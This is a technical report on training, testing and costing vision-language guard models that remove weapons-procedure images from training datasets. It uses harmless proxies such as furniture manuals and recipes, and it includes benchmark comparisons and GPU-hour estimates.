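The training set needs near-miss negatives, meaning harmless images that share most features with the images of weapons procedures. Without them, the model could learn to flag every line drawing if the harmless images were all random photographs, or every picture of a weapon if they were all diagrams of other things.

The table shows a set for the furniture rule.

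| Image | Correct verdict | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Full assembly sheet for a stool | Remove | Treating harmless-looking drawings as safe |
| Close-up of a screw going into a stool's joint | Remove | Relying on a recognisable stool |
| Parts list with names and quantities | Remove | Relying on arrows and panels |
| Photograph of a finished stool | Keep | Flagging every stool |
| Assembly sheet with the steps erased and the parts scattered | Keep | Flagging every drawing of furniture |
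| Leaflet on opening a folding chair | Keep | Flagging every arrow |
| Illustrated bread recipe | Keep | Flagging every set of instructions |

A weapons version would need the same variety. Positive examples would include ordered instruction sheets, single pages from them, detailed annotated diagrams and screenshots of parts lists. Negative examples would include news photographs, museum displays, simple diagrams that only name parts, safe-storage leaflets, ordinary workshop manuals and school laboratory exercises. These are easy to collect and mostly harmless to keep.

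LlavaGuard's developers collected at least 100 images for each category, which is a rough guide to the minimum needed. Procedures probably need more, because a photographed notebook page, a wordless drawing and a screenshot look very different.

### Who could label the images

Much of the labelling needs no knowledge of weapons, because anyone can check whether a page has numbered steps, quantities or named parts. A VLM can do much of this checking. Song and colleagues made their labels by applying written rules to answers from three VLMs, and reviewers judged 95% of the labels reasonable. People who applied the same policies without seeing the labels got 88% right on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other, so careful readers still make mistakes with explicit rules.

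Subject experts have to decide whether an unfamiliar page concerns a weapon and whether its details would help anyone. These experts are few and expensive, so it makes sense to show them only the images that pass the checks on form.

Text classifiers for CBRN material give some idea of how far a modest amount of expert work can go. O'Brien and colleagues started from papers that experts had already sorted, 24,453 on worrying topics in biology and 66,360 on ordinary biology. The ordinary papers served as near-miss negatives. Nearly everything in the collection was a scientific paper, though, and a classifier trained on it might have missed the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The researchers dealt with this in three ways:

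- A language model rewrote each worrying paper, and a sample of the ordinary ones, as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article.
- A larger model labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged.
- The researchers added labelled documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law as further negatives.

The final training set had 198,184 documents, and about a third of them were worrying. An image classifier would have the same problem if all its positive examples came from scanned manuals.

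A second stage was useful because the blocklist flagged many harmless documents. On the papers and their rewritten versions, it had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. Precision fell to 44.0% when the researchers added the labelled web documents. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the blocklist had selected those documents. Neither figure predicts precision on ordinary web data, where worrying documents are far rarer.

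Chen and colleagues also used a classifier to find harmful CBRN text before pretraining. They report a 33% reduction, relative to random guessing, in the accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data. This shows that the classifier caught enough material to affect the model, but it doesn't measure the classifier's error rate.

Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught concerning messages from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but it also flagged some harmless discussions of current events. The company recognised these as harmless after another system summarised several flagged conversations together. It concluded that synthetic data captures such grey areas poorly. A curator should therefore take at least some negatives from the dataset that the filter will run on, especially harmless images that an early version flags by mistake.

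### The risk of holding the examples

The training set would be a collection of weapons instructions that experts had checked and sorted, so it would save an attacker the work of finding the good ones, even if every image were already public. The worrying biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used are available only to registered users, and a set of actual weapons procedures would need much tighter control.

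The trained model can also be misused. Helff and colleagues warn that someone could use LlavaGuard to collect unsafe images instead of removing them. Anyone with a large web dataset could use an accurate detector of weapons procedures to find those procedures, so its developer has a good reason not to publish the weights.

Some training methods would increase the risk that a guard model learns the procedures it is meant to filter. SafeGuard-VL's first stage teaches a model to describe the unsafe parts of an image in detail. Describing violence gives the model little dangerous knowledge, but describing weapons procedures would teach it to write out the instructions, which is the ability the curator wants to keep out of other models. Training on detailed rationales has a similar problem. A model trained only to answer "yes" or "no" could still learn something from the images, but it would get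 no practice in explaining them.

Harmless substitutes can greatly reduce how much hazardous material the curator needs. O'Brien and colleagues explain that filtering proxy knowledge instead of dangerous facts let them be relatively open about their data and results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as the substitute. In its largest models (1.8 billion parameters), filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have.

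A curator could apply the same idea to images by training a model on furniture manuals, recipes and repair guides to recognise steps, quantities and named parts. The curator would then need real weapons procedures only for the subject question and a small final test. The curator would have to check that the skill carries over, since a model trained on clean printed manuals may do badly on a photographed handwritten page.

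Anyone who holds real examples should also avoid sending them to outside services such as commercial image editors, labelling companies and hosted VLMs, because each would receive copies. This rules out some of the cheapest ways to expand the set.

### Why training on one policy can backfire

The simplest training objective is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to write the correct answer for each example. The experiments in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* suggest that this works badly when every example uses the same policy.

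The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one of SafeEditBench's policies at a time and tested it on all five. Training on L1, which allows everything, produced a model that scored zero on the other four because it always answered "safe", the only answer in its training data. Training on L4, a fairly conventional policy, raised the score on L4 from 70.87 to 73.68 but lowered it from 20.59 to 14.55 on the looser L2 and from 70.34 to 58.41 on the stricter L5. With only 62 pairs of images, the smaller differences mean little.

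QwenGuard, the same base model fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data, lost more of its general ability. Its average score on four general tests of image understanding fell from 56.92 to 35.98. Its score on BLINK, a set of visual multiple-choice questions, fell from 54.66 to 12.05. Random guessing should score higher than that, so the model was probably writing safety reports instead of choosing an answer.

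SafeGuard-VL's developers tried to avoid both problems with two stages of training.

1. **Caption training.** They collected about 100,000 unsafe images from the internet. The base model wrote a caption for each, usually leaving out the unsafe details, and a more permissive model put them back in. SafeGuard-VL then learned to write the fuller captions. This stage contains no safe or unsafe verdicts.
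2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model receives an image and a policy and writes several answers. Answers with the correct verdict earn a reward, and training makes them more likely. Because the model learns from text it wrote itself, its general abilities should change less.

The table gives F1 on UnsafeBench and the average on the four general tests.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UnsafeBench | General tests |
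|---|---|---|
| None | 41.71 | 56.92 |
| Supervised, LlavaGuard's data (QwenGuard) | 43.56 | 35.98 |
| Reinforcement learning only, same data | 62.39 | 57.02 |
| Captions only | 66.96 | 53.37 |
| Captions, then reinforcement learning | 72.16 | 53.09 |

The full method lowered general ability by almost four points, although the developers describe that ability as stable across their versions. Reinforcement learning alone preserved it and still gave most of the improvement on UnsafeBench. Skipping the captions also avoids teaching the model to describe procedures, so reinforcement learning alone is the better choice for a weapons filter.

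### Boundary pairs

Song and colleagues used a different method to make a model's decisions depend on the policy. PolicyShiftGuard's first stage is supervised training on 3,000 examples, with the order and labels of the policies shuffled so that the model can't memorise their positions. The second stage uses 1,908 boundary pairs, each of which presents the same image under a policy that blocks it and under one that permits it.

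For the stool-assembly page, one prompt forbids assembly drawings and the other allows them. The model gives each prompt a score for how strongly it favours the answer "true", meaning that the image breaks the policy. The pair loss is:

pair loss = max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

The margin m is the smallest acceptable gap between the two scores. Suppose m is 1. If the model gives the stool page 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.4 under the permitting one, the gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4, so training pushes the scores further apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always 1.

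The full objective adds this loss to three others, which train the exact answer, the choice between "true" and "false", and the category number. Song and colleagues removed the pair loss to test what it contributes. The table gives average F1 on PolicyShiftBench.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
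| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Compared with stopping after the first stage, the second stage with the pair loss gained 4.0 points for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller one. The larger model scored 17.7 points higher with the pair loss than without it, but much of that difference is because the second stage made the model worse when the pair loss was left out.

The second stage improved performance where a curator needs it, raising F1 from 57.9 to 67.0 on policies that the larger model hadn't seen in training. But the paired score on familiar policies fell from 83.1 to 73.8, so a curator who will only use one rule might do just as well without the second stage.

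Because the image stays the same within a boundary pair, the model learns to apply the rule but not to tell an assembly sheet from a labelled diagram. To learn that distinction, a procedure filter also needs pairs of similar images under one rule, like the edited images described earlier. The boundary pairs can use entirely harmless pictures, such as furniture, since a model can learn to follow the rule from these as well as from pictures of weapons.

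Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a model that reasons before it answers. The larger version reached an average F1 of 64.6, well below the 76.9 from short answers and boundary pairs. This seems to conflict with SafeGuard-VL's results, where reinforcement learning did much better than supervised training, but the supervised models were very different. QwenGuard was trained to write long reports under variations of a single policy, whereas PolicyShiftGuard's training used many policies and answers of a few words. Varied policies and short answers may matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

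### Checking what the model has lost

The three image benchmarks that Song and colleagues used all measure safety judgements, so their results don't show whether PolicyShiftGuard lost general abilities, as QwenGuard did. A curator should compare any fine-tuned model with its base model on tasks unrelated to safety. For a procedure filter, the most relevant are reading small text in diagrams, answering factual questions about a picture and following the requested format. A drop in these abilities would matter even if safety scores improved, particularly if the curator wants to split the rule into separate questions.

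One possible repair is to average the weights of several models. Shieldstral combines 60% of a model trained on all the data, 30% of a version trained without the rewritten text, and 10% of a general instruction-following model. On the validation set of unfamiliar written categories, merging raised F1 from 84.4% to 88.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the version trained without the rewritten text, since adding only the general model raised F1 to 84.6%.

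The merge also raised Shieldstral's precision from 75.9% to 92.0% but lowered its recall from 95.0% to 85.7%. A chatbot developer might welcome that trade-off, but a curator removing weapons procedures would probably prefer the unmerged model or lower the merged model's threshold to regain some recall.

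## Testing whether a guard model recognises a procedure

We found no public test of whether guard models detect weapons procedures in images, though AI companies may have private ones. The closest public tests label other things, such as weapons, violent scenes or harmful questions about a picture. A curator therefore has to build a test, most of which can use harmless material such as furniture manuals and recipes.

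### What the existing test sets label

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled whole scenes in *UnsafeBench*, rather than objects as in the weapon-photo sets discussed earlier. They searched LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures using 158 keywords for 11 kinds of unsafe content, then judged the 12,932 results themselves. One category, "Illegal Activity", doesn't separate pictures of crimes from instructions for committing them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that SafeGuard-VL scored an F1 of 62.0 on this category, but that score gives little indication of how well the model recognises procedures.

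Qu and colleagues also set aside 2,786 images they couldn't judge, such as blurry ones or ones with unreadable text. A bad photograph of a page of instructions could easily have been among them. Even with these broad labels, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The benchmark in *SingGuard* comes closer, but its category for making weapons also covers illegal sales and the criminal use of weapons. The category would include both an advertisement for illegal guns and an assembly drawing, so even a separate score for it would not show how many instruction sheets a model catches.

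Multimodal test sets about CBRN weapons mostly label requests. *Beyond Text* (2025) includes 1,000 adversarial prompts on the subject. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, use technical images such as schematics and floor plans, but they measure whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer about the image, not whether a guard model flags it. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tests only text and withholds its full prompt set as too sensitive.

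Amazon's Chem-Vision test, described in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), uses expert-collected pictures of chemical structures. A model has to recognise the chemical, assess its hazard and decide whether to answer a question about it. This requires expert knowledge of a technical image, but a chemical structure identifies a substance without showing how to make it.

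### Reading an image and judging it

To catch an instruction sheet, a guard model has to read the image, including the steps and how the parts fit together, and then judge the content against the rule. A model that misses a sheet may have failed at either task. Higher resolution or a stronger base model may fix poor reading, while poor judgement needs a clearer rule or fine-tuning.

Guard models are known to be weak at judgement. Even SingGuard's best mode was right only 57% of the time when a new rule should have changed the label of some content from safe to unsafe. Several recent benchmarks measure how well models read technical images.

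*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can list every item in a diagram and every connection between the items. It uses 1,200 test diagrams drawn by a program, including workflows, circuits and food webs, and 162 real diagrams from another benchmark. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The last row is for Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning on 18,000 diagrams from the same program.

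| Model | Items | Connections | Connections, workflows only | Connections, real diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2 | 46.1 | 59.9 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 85.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 74.5 |
| Ariadne (fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B) | 97.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 60.9 |

All four models can name what is in a diagram. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of many guard models, is much worse at working out how the items connect. That matters for procedures because two steps in a manual can show the same parts connected differently. Still, a filter only has to detect that a page contains steps, which should be easier than listing every connection. The model may therefore do better as a filter than its score suggests.

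Fine-tuning doubled the small model's score on the program's diagrams but helped far less on real ones. A curator who fine-tunes a guard model on one style of manual should likewise expect less improvement on other styles, and should test the model on them.

Guo and colleagues also asked for the items first and the connections afterwards. This raised the fine-tuned model's score from 80.0 to 91.6 but lowered GPT-5.6's from 81.1 to 77.1. Splitting a rule into separate questions may therefore help one model and hurt another, so it is worth comparing this approach with a single prompt.

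Real manuals are harder still. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-32B on 494 parts diagrams from US military repair manuals, mostly for vehicles and engines. The models listed between 61% and 87% of the numbered parts, but an answer counted as a match if it had the right number, even if the name was wrong. The names were not in the picture, and the models' guesses were often far from the manual's wording. When the models were also given the parts table, they averaged between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5 on 60 open questions.

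The prompt made a large difference for GPT-5.2, the one model so affected, which found 61% of the parts when asked directly and 82% when told to work step by step. This was largely because it often failed to produce a complete, well-formed list without that instruction. A test of a guard model should count such failures separately, because they are weak evidence of what the model can see.

Results from laboratory work are mixed:

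- Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, found that leading models read a scientific figure well when they receive it by itself. They did worse when they received the whole paper, and worse again when they had to find the paper first. A dataset image resembles the first case, unless it is a scan of a full page.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, asked what was happening in an experiment or what to do next, using photographs, spectra and other records. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. On a smaller set of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, close to the 45.9% average of five PhD participants, so the low scores partly reflect hard questions.
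- *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026) tested models on scientific charts. The accuracy of some GPT and Claude models in naming the type of plot fell markedly as the number of panels grew, while Gemini and a GPT model with more reasoning stayed fairly stable. Instruction sheets also tend to have many panels.

Li and colleagues also replaced the pictures with ones from other questions. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models used the pictures but still earned about half as many points with the wrong ones. *ChemArgus* (2026), reviewing earlier chemistry benchmarks, concludes that models lose points because they fail to see what is in the images, not because they lack general knowledge.

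The strongest general models can probably read most clear instruction sheets well enough for a filter, and newer models have come out since these tests. It is less certain that small models can, especially on crowded pages. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can apply a rule, so a good score is necessary for a guard model but not sufficient.

### A test built from harmless procedures

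The test uses matched sets, each showing one object in four versions that look as similar as possible. It applies the earlier rule against furniture-assembly instructions.

| Version | What the image shows | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | A line drawing of a finished stool | Keep |
| Labelled diagram | The same drawing, with the seat, legs and rails named | Keep |
| Ordered steps | Numbered panels with arrows showing where each part goes | Remove |
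| Details removed | The same numbered panels, with blank spaces in place of the arrows, screws and joints | Keep |

The last version looks like an instruction sheet but doesn't help anyone build a stool, so it tests whether the model responds to the content of the steps or only to the layout. SafeEditBench used a similar method, changing one part of an unsafe image and leaving the rest alone.

The earlier prompt treats numbered panels as a sign of a step, so for this version it needs another line in the "can" list, such as "Show numbered panels that do not reveal how any parts join". Without this line, a model that flags the stripped sheet is arguably following the rule.

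All four versions should have the same drawing style, size and background. If the version showing only the object were a colour photograph and the rest were line drawings, a model could get that version right just by telling photographs from drawings.

A reasonable test might have 100 sets, with 25 each on furniture, cooking, bicycle repair and paper folding. The curator runs each set under the rule for its own subject, then again under the rule for a different subject, where the right verdict is always "keep". The second run catches models that flag any kind of instructions, and it needs no new images. Some sheets should be clean scans, and others phone photographs or handwritten notes. If the curator has fine-tuned the model on harmless manuals, the test should use subjects those manuals didn't cover.

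### Reading the results

The counts below are invented. The first four columns each show how many of 100 images the model flagged. It judged each set under the rule for that set's subject. The fifth column shows how many sets the model got right on all four verdicts.

| Model | Object alone | Labelled diagram | Ordered steps | Details removed | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
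| B | 4 | 91 | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 92 | 85 | 13 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 90 | 9 | 78 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

**Model A recognises objects.** It flags all four versions because each concerns a stool, a loaf or a bicycle. It therefore has the highest recall in the table, but also 293 false alarms.

Model B keeps plain drawings but flags nearly any image with labels or panels, so it would probably remove many textbook diagrams from a real dataset.

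**Model C reacts to layout.** It recognises the look of an instruction sheet, but its output hardly changes when the useful details are removed. This may be good enough for a filter, because few real sheets have blanks where the details should be. The model could still miss a procedure with an unusual layout, such as a single page of handwritten notes.

**Model D follows the rule.** It flags the ordered steps and little else. The second run with the rules swapped would show whether its flags also depend on the subject.

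**Model E flags almost nothing.** Its results look like Llama Guard 3 Vision's on LlavaGuard's test images.

Overall accuracy would hide most of this. Model E catches only three instruction sheets but still gets 300 of the 400 verdicts (75%) right, because three of the four versions should stay in the dataset. Model C catches 92 instruction sheets and scores 74%. Model D stands out clearly on overall accuracy, but Model C looks nearly as bad as Model A. A curator who mainly cares about missed procedures should look at the ordered-steps column first, then use the others to see what the model is reacting to.

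If a model flags 90 of 100 sheets, its true rate for similar sheets could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so the test can't distinguish small differences such as Model C's 92 and Model D's 90.

To find out why a model misses a sheet, the curator can ask it factual questions about the sheet, such as how many steps it has and what joins the seat in step 3. Suppose a model keeps 40 of the 100 instruction sheets by mistake. If it answers the questions correctly for 35 of those 40, it can read the steps but isn't applying the rule. If it answers correctly for only five, most of the mistakes come from poor reading. LlavaGuard may respond to such questions with a safety report, so the curator can ask its base model instead, though fine-tuning could have changed how well LlavaGuard reads.

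A harder reading check can adapt the protocol questions in LABBench2, for which experts changed one detail of a laboratory protocol so that the experiment would fail, then asked the model to find the error. A curator could swap two panels of the stool sheet and ask the model which step is out of order. A model that relies on layout alone could not tell. The filter should still remove the altered sheet, because a reader could learn most of the procedure from it.

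### What the harmless test leaves out

A model that passes this test can tell instructions from other pictures of the same thing, but it may still fail to recognise that a page concerns a weapon. Recognising the subject can take specialist knowledge, as with the chemical structures in Chem-Vision, and furniture manuals don't test that knowledge.

The model may also behave differently when the content is dangerous. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that a general VLM tended to leave unsafe details out of its captions, and attributes this to the model's safety training. Such a model could describe every step of a stool manual but describe a weapons page only vaguely, or refuse to answer. *SingGuard* counts an answer without a verdict as an error. For a filter, recording refusals separately and sending those images to review would be more useful, since a refusal may indicate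 hazardous content.

The choice of proxy also matters, because a manual for building a stool shares only its form with a weapons procedure, whereas the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used shared much of their vocabulary and subject matter with the dangerous material. Ordinary laboratory exercises and workshop manuals would be a closer proxy, but experts would have to check that they are harmless.

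A small restricted test could fill part of this gap. Experts who already have lawful access to real procedures could assemble perhaps 50 matched sets and run the model on a computer without an internet connection. Their choices of which details to remove from the fourth version in each set would reveal which details matter most, so those choices need the same protection as the procedures. Two experts should label each image independently, since even the broad categories in UnsafeBench produced considerable disagreement.

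The curator would receive only counts and general descriptions of the errors, such as "missed most handwritten pages". *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* is a precedent because it describes its methods without releasing all its prompts.

Fifty sets are enough to reveal a serious failure but not to prove that a filter is reliable. Even if the model flagged all 50 real procedures, it could still miss about 6% of similar ones. The restricted test results would also show whether the harmless test is a useful guide. If several models rank in roughly the same order on both tests, the curator can use the harmless test after each change to the prompt or the model, and ask the experts to repeat the restricted test only before a full run.

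## How fast guard models run and what a large dataset would cost

Guard models that give short answers take roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per image on one A100, a common data-centre GPU. Checking a billion images at that speed would take tens of thousands of GPU-hours. A company training a large model could afford this, but a university group might not. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict can take more than ten times as long, so a curator would probably use it only for difficult images.

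### What sets the time per image

A VLM first reads its whole input, meaning the image and the policy prompt, in one pass that handles all the tokens together. That pass also produces the first token of the answer. Every later token needs another pass, and the model can't start on it until the previous one is finished. Roughly:

> time per image = time to read the input + (output tokens − 1) × time per token

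The time a guard model takes to read an image depends partly on the image's size. Llama Guard 3 Vision takes each image as four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, according to Chi and colleagues, for a total of 1.25 million pixels. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 resizes each image to a single square of 896 by 896 pixels, or 0.80 million. If both encoders used patches 14 pixels wide, Llama Guard would process 6,400 patches per image and Nemotron 4,096. Reading time isn't exactly proportional to the number of pixels, because many VLMs merge neighbouring patches before passing them to the language model.

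Halving an image's width and height removes three quarters of its patches, which can save money but may make small labels unreadable. A curator should therefore test the guard model on the matched furniture and recipe images at several resolutions before choosing one.

The policy prompt also adds to the reading time. Every prompt in PolicyShiftBench contains seven policies, and LlavaGuard's default prompt has detailed rules for nine categories. A curator with a single rule needs a much shorter prompt, so the published times are probably somewhat too high for this use.

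Software can also reuse most of the computation for the policy. In most language models, each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the policy comes before the image, its results are the same every time, so the software can compute them once and store them. When the image comes first, the policy's results change with each image, and the model has to process the policy a billion times. SingGuard's default template puts the policy first. Moving the policy in a model designed to take it after the image might change the verdicts, so a curator should test this first.

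### Asking several questions about one image

The opposite order works better for a curator who splits a rule into separate questions, because the image stays the same while the questions change. *SingGuard* describes a way to exploit this, called a Rule Isolation Mask. The paper reports that checking each rule separately was more reliable than putting all the rules in one prompt, where unrelated rules interfered with each other and the model missed violations. But with separate checks, the model had to read the same image once per rule.

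With the mask, the model processes the image once and handles all the rules in parallel. Each rule's tokens can attend to the image but not to the other rules, and the software numbers them as if that rule came directly after the image. With 30 rules, this made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times as fast.

The furniture rule had five questions. If reading an image takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and each question adds 10 ms, five separate checks would take 5 × (100 + 10) = 550 ms, while five checks that share one reading of the image would take 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 ms. Splitting a rule therefore doesn't have to take five times as long as a single prompt, although the mask requires custom code.

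### A written rationale or a single token

LlavaGuard's JSON answer for the stool page, with its rating, category and two-sentence rationale, would take roughly 40 to 50 tokens. PolicyShiftGuard usually finishes its answer within five tokens. The model in *Shieldstral* writes no text, because its score comes from the values for "yes" and "no" after a single pass over the input.

A curator could probably use LlavaGuard in much the same way. LlavaGuard writes its rating before its rationale, so a program could supply the start of the JSON answer, up to the rating, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Safe" and "Unsafe" there. This would be faster and would give the curator a score with an adjustable threshold. The model could still write full rationales for the few images it flags, to help human reviewers.

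This shortcut doesn't work for models that write out their reasoning first, because their verdict depends on that text. For *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 123,000 examples averaging about five written reasoning steps each. They also trained an "Eco" version that uses fewer tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the Eco version's average F1 on text was almost unchanged (79.8 against 79.9), but its F1 on images alone fell from 70.8 to 64.8. Shorter reasoning seems to have hurt performance most on images alone, which are the kind of input a curator has.

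However, longer reasoning does not always produce a better verdict. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on nine sets of custom-policy questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the score on five sets, lowered it on three and made no difference on one. NVIDIA's sample code allows up to 500 output tokens with reasoning and 100 without, so the extra cost could be considerable.

Song and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B, a general VLM, took 0.12 seconds per image when it answered directly and 13.1 seconds when it reasoned first, about 110 times as long. It followed policy changes better when it reasoned, but few curators could spend that long on every image in a web dataset.

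### GPU-hours and dollars for a billion images

The number of GPU-hours needed per billion images is the time per image in seconds, multiplied by 1,000,000,000 and divided by 3,600. At 0.075 seconds per image, for example, a billion images take 75 million seconds, or about 20,800 GPU-hours.

The table does this for several guard models. Helff and colleagues timed LlavaGuard, and Song and colleagues timed the others on PolicyShiftBench. Both groups used one A100 per model, and neither gives a batch size (the number of images the GPU processes together) for its timings. Rental prices depend on the provider and contract length, so the last column assumes a range of $1 to $3 per GPU-hour. A curator can get a better estimate by using an actual quote.

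| Model | Time per image | GPU-hours per billion images | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 75 ms | 20,800 | $21,000 to $62,000 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 134 ms | 37,200 | $37,000 to $112,000 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 164 ms | 45,500 | $46,000 to $137,000 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 212 ms | 58,800 | $59,000 to $176,000 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 260 or 335 ms | 72,300 or 93,100 | $72,000 to $279,000 |
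| Llama Guard 4 | 278 ms | 77,200 | $77,000 to $232,000 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 3,300 ms | 917,000 | $0.9 million to $2.8 million |

LlavaGuard-7B has two figures because Helff and colleagues report only that the smaller model is "347% faster". If that means the 7B model takes 3.47 times as long, it needs 0.26 seconds per image. If it means the smaller model is 4.47 times as fast (a 347% increase in speed), the 7B model needs about 0.34 seconds.

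LlavaGuard-0.5B's 75 ms may not be comparable with the other times. If the model processed one image at a time and wrote a 40-token answer for each, it would have less than 2 ms per token, which is very fast even for a small model. Helff and colleagues add that the model's speed advantage grows with GPU memory. This suggests that they processed images in batches, since a small model leaves more memory free for a large batch.

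Comparing PolicyShiftGuard-7B with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is fairer because the two models are the same size and received the same images and policies. The base model took 273 ms, over 100 ms longer than PolicyShiftGuard. The benchmark's instructions ask for a short reason after the verdict, which PolicyShiftGuard has learned to leave out. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to these shorter answers.

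With 80 A100s, PolicyShiftGuard-7B would need about 24 days to classify a billion images, and GuardReasoner-VL-7B would need about 16 months. Classifying the largest web datasets would be expensive even with short answers. At PolicyShiftGuard-7B's speed, 100 billion images would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours and cost between $4.6 million and $13.7 million at the assumed prices.

Song and colleagues also timed three models that companies host on their own servers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took just over a second per image, and Gemini 3 Flash took six seconds. These times are a poor guide to cost, because a curator can send many requests at once and the companies usually charge by the token. If each image cost a tenth of a cent, a billion images would cost $1 million.

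### Batching and overhead

The GPU-hours in the table are probably upper estimates for most of these models, because a GPU that handles one image at a time wastes much of its capacity while the model generates text. For each output token, the GPU loads all the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. With a batch of 32 images, it can use each load for all 32. Batching helps less with reading the input, because one image and a policy already contain enough tokens to keep the GPU busy.

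Suppose a guard model takes 150 ms to read an image and then generates 100 tokens at 20 ms each. Processing one image at a time therefore takes 2.15 seconds per image. If each generation step takes 30 ms in a batch of 32, the GPU generates all 32 answers in 3 seconds, or 94 ms per answer. The total per image falls to about 0.24 seconds, even if batching doesn't speed up the reading.

Batching therefore speeds up models that write long outputs much more than models that produce a single token. If Song and colleagues ran GuardReasoner-VL-7B on one image at a time, the estimate of 917,000 GPU-hours for that model could be several times too high, and the gap between it and the short-answer models would be smaller than in the table.

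Overhead raises the estimate. Song and colleagues also timed their complete test runs. PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 12 to 13 minutes for 2,000 examples, or 0.36 to 0.39 seconds each, which is more than twice its reported time per image. At that rate, about 2.7 images per second, a billion images would take over 100,000 GPU-hours instead of 45,500.

The extra time presumably went on loading the model, opening image files and similar work. A long run loads the model only once, so that time would become negligible. Opening a billion image files takes significant time, but CPUs can prepare the next batch while the GPU processes the current one. A badly organised run could leave expensive GPUs idle while images load.

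The times also vary from run to run. When Song and colleagues repeated their tests, the standard deviation was 13 ms for Llama Guard 4 and 32 ms for QwenGuard. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, it was 115 ms, which is more than the model's average time of 89 ms.

A short trial would give a curator a much better estimate than any published figure. It should use perhaps 100,000 randomly chosen images, with the same prompt, resolution, GPU and batch size as the full run. If the trial takes two hours on one GPU, a billion images will take about 20,000 GPU-hours.

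### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

SingGuard has a hybrid mode that gets much of the benefit of reasoning for little more than the cost of a quick answer. The model first writes only "safe" or "unsafe". The software then calculates how confident the model is in that label:

> confidence = p(chosen label) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each label as its next token. If the confidence reaches a user-set threshold, the model stops (called early exit). Otherwise it goes through the rules one by one and then gives a final answer.

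For example, suppose SingGuard assigns a page from a stool manual a probability of 0.60 for "safe" and 0.20 for "unsafe", with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. Its confidence in "safe" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. That is above a threshold of 0.7, so the model stops there and the page stays in the dataset. If the threshold were 0.9, the model would reason about the page before giving a final answer.

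The table compares the three modes. Its accuracy figures come from SingGuard's test of added rules, and the last column covers only cases where a new rule should change the verdict from safe to unsafe.

| Mode | Time per sample | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (verdict and category only) | 0.43 s | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 s | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| Slow (always reasons) | 7.28 s | 74.2% | 57.0% |

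*SingGuard* doesn't give the hardware or batch size for these times, so they aren't comparable with the A100 figures. They still allow a rough estimate of how often the hybrid mode reasons. If an early exit takes 0.43 seconds and a full answer takes 7.28, an average of 0.67 means that about 4% of samples needed reasoning. An early exit is probably quicker than the fast mode because it leaves out the category, but even if it took no time, the share would be only about 9%.

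Early exit catches only the mistakes that the model is unsure about, which is a serious weakness in a weapons filter. If SingGuard labels a neat line drawing safe with high confidence because similar drawings in its training data were safe, it will stop before checking the new rule. *SingGuard* says that the confidence values may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which would include most technical drawings of weapons.

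A curator can reduce this risk by requiring more confidence for a "safe" label than for an "unsafe" one. But nearly every image in a web dataset is safe, so a stricter threshold could send many of them to the slow mode. If the 7.28 seconds was measured on one GPU, each additional 1% of images sent there would add about 20,000 GPU-hours per billion images in the dataset, nearly as much as running LlavaGuard-0.5B over the whole dataset.

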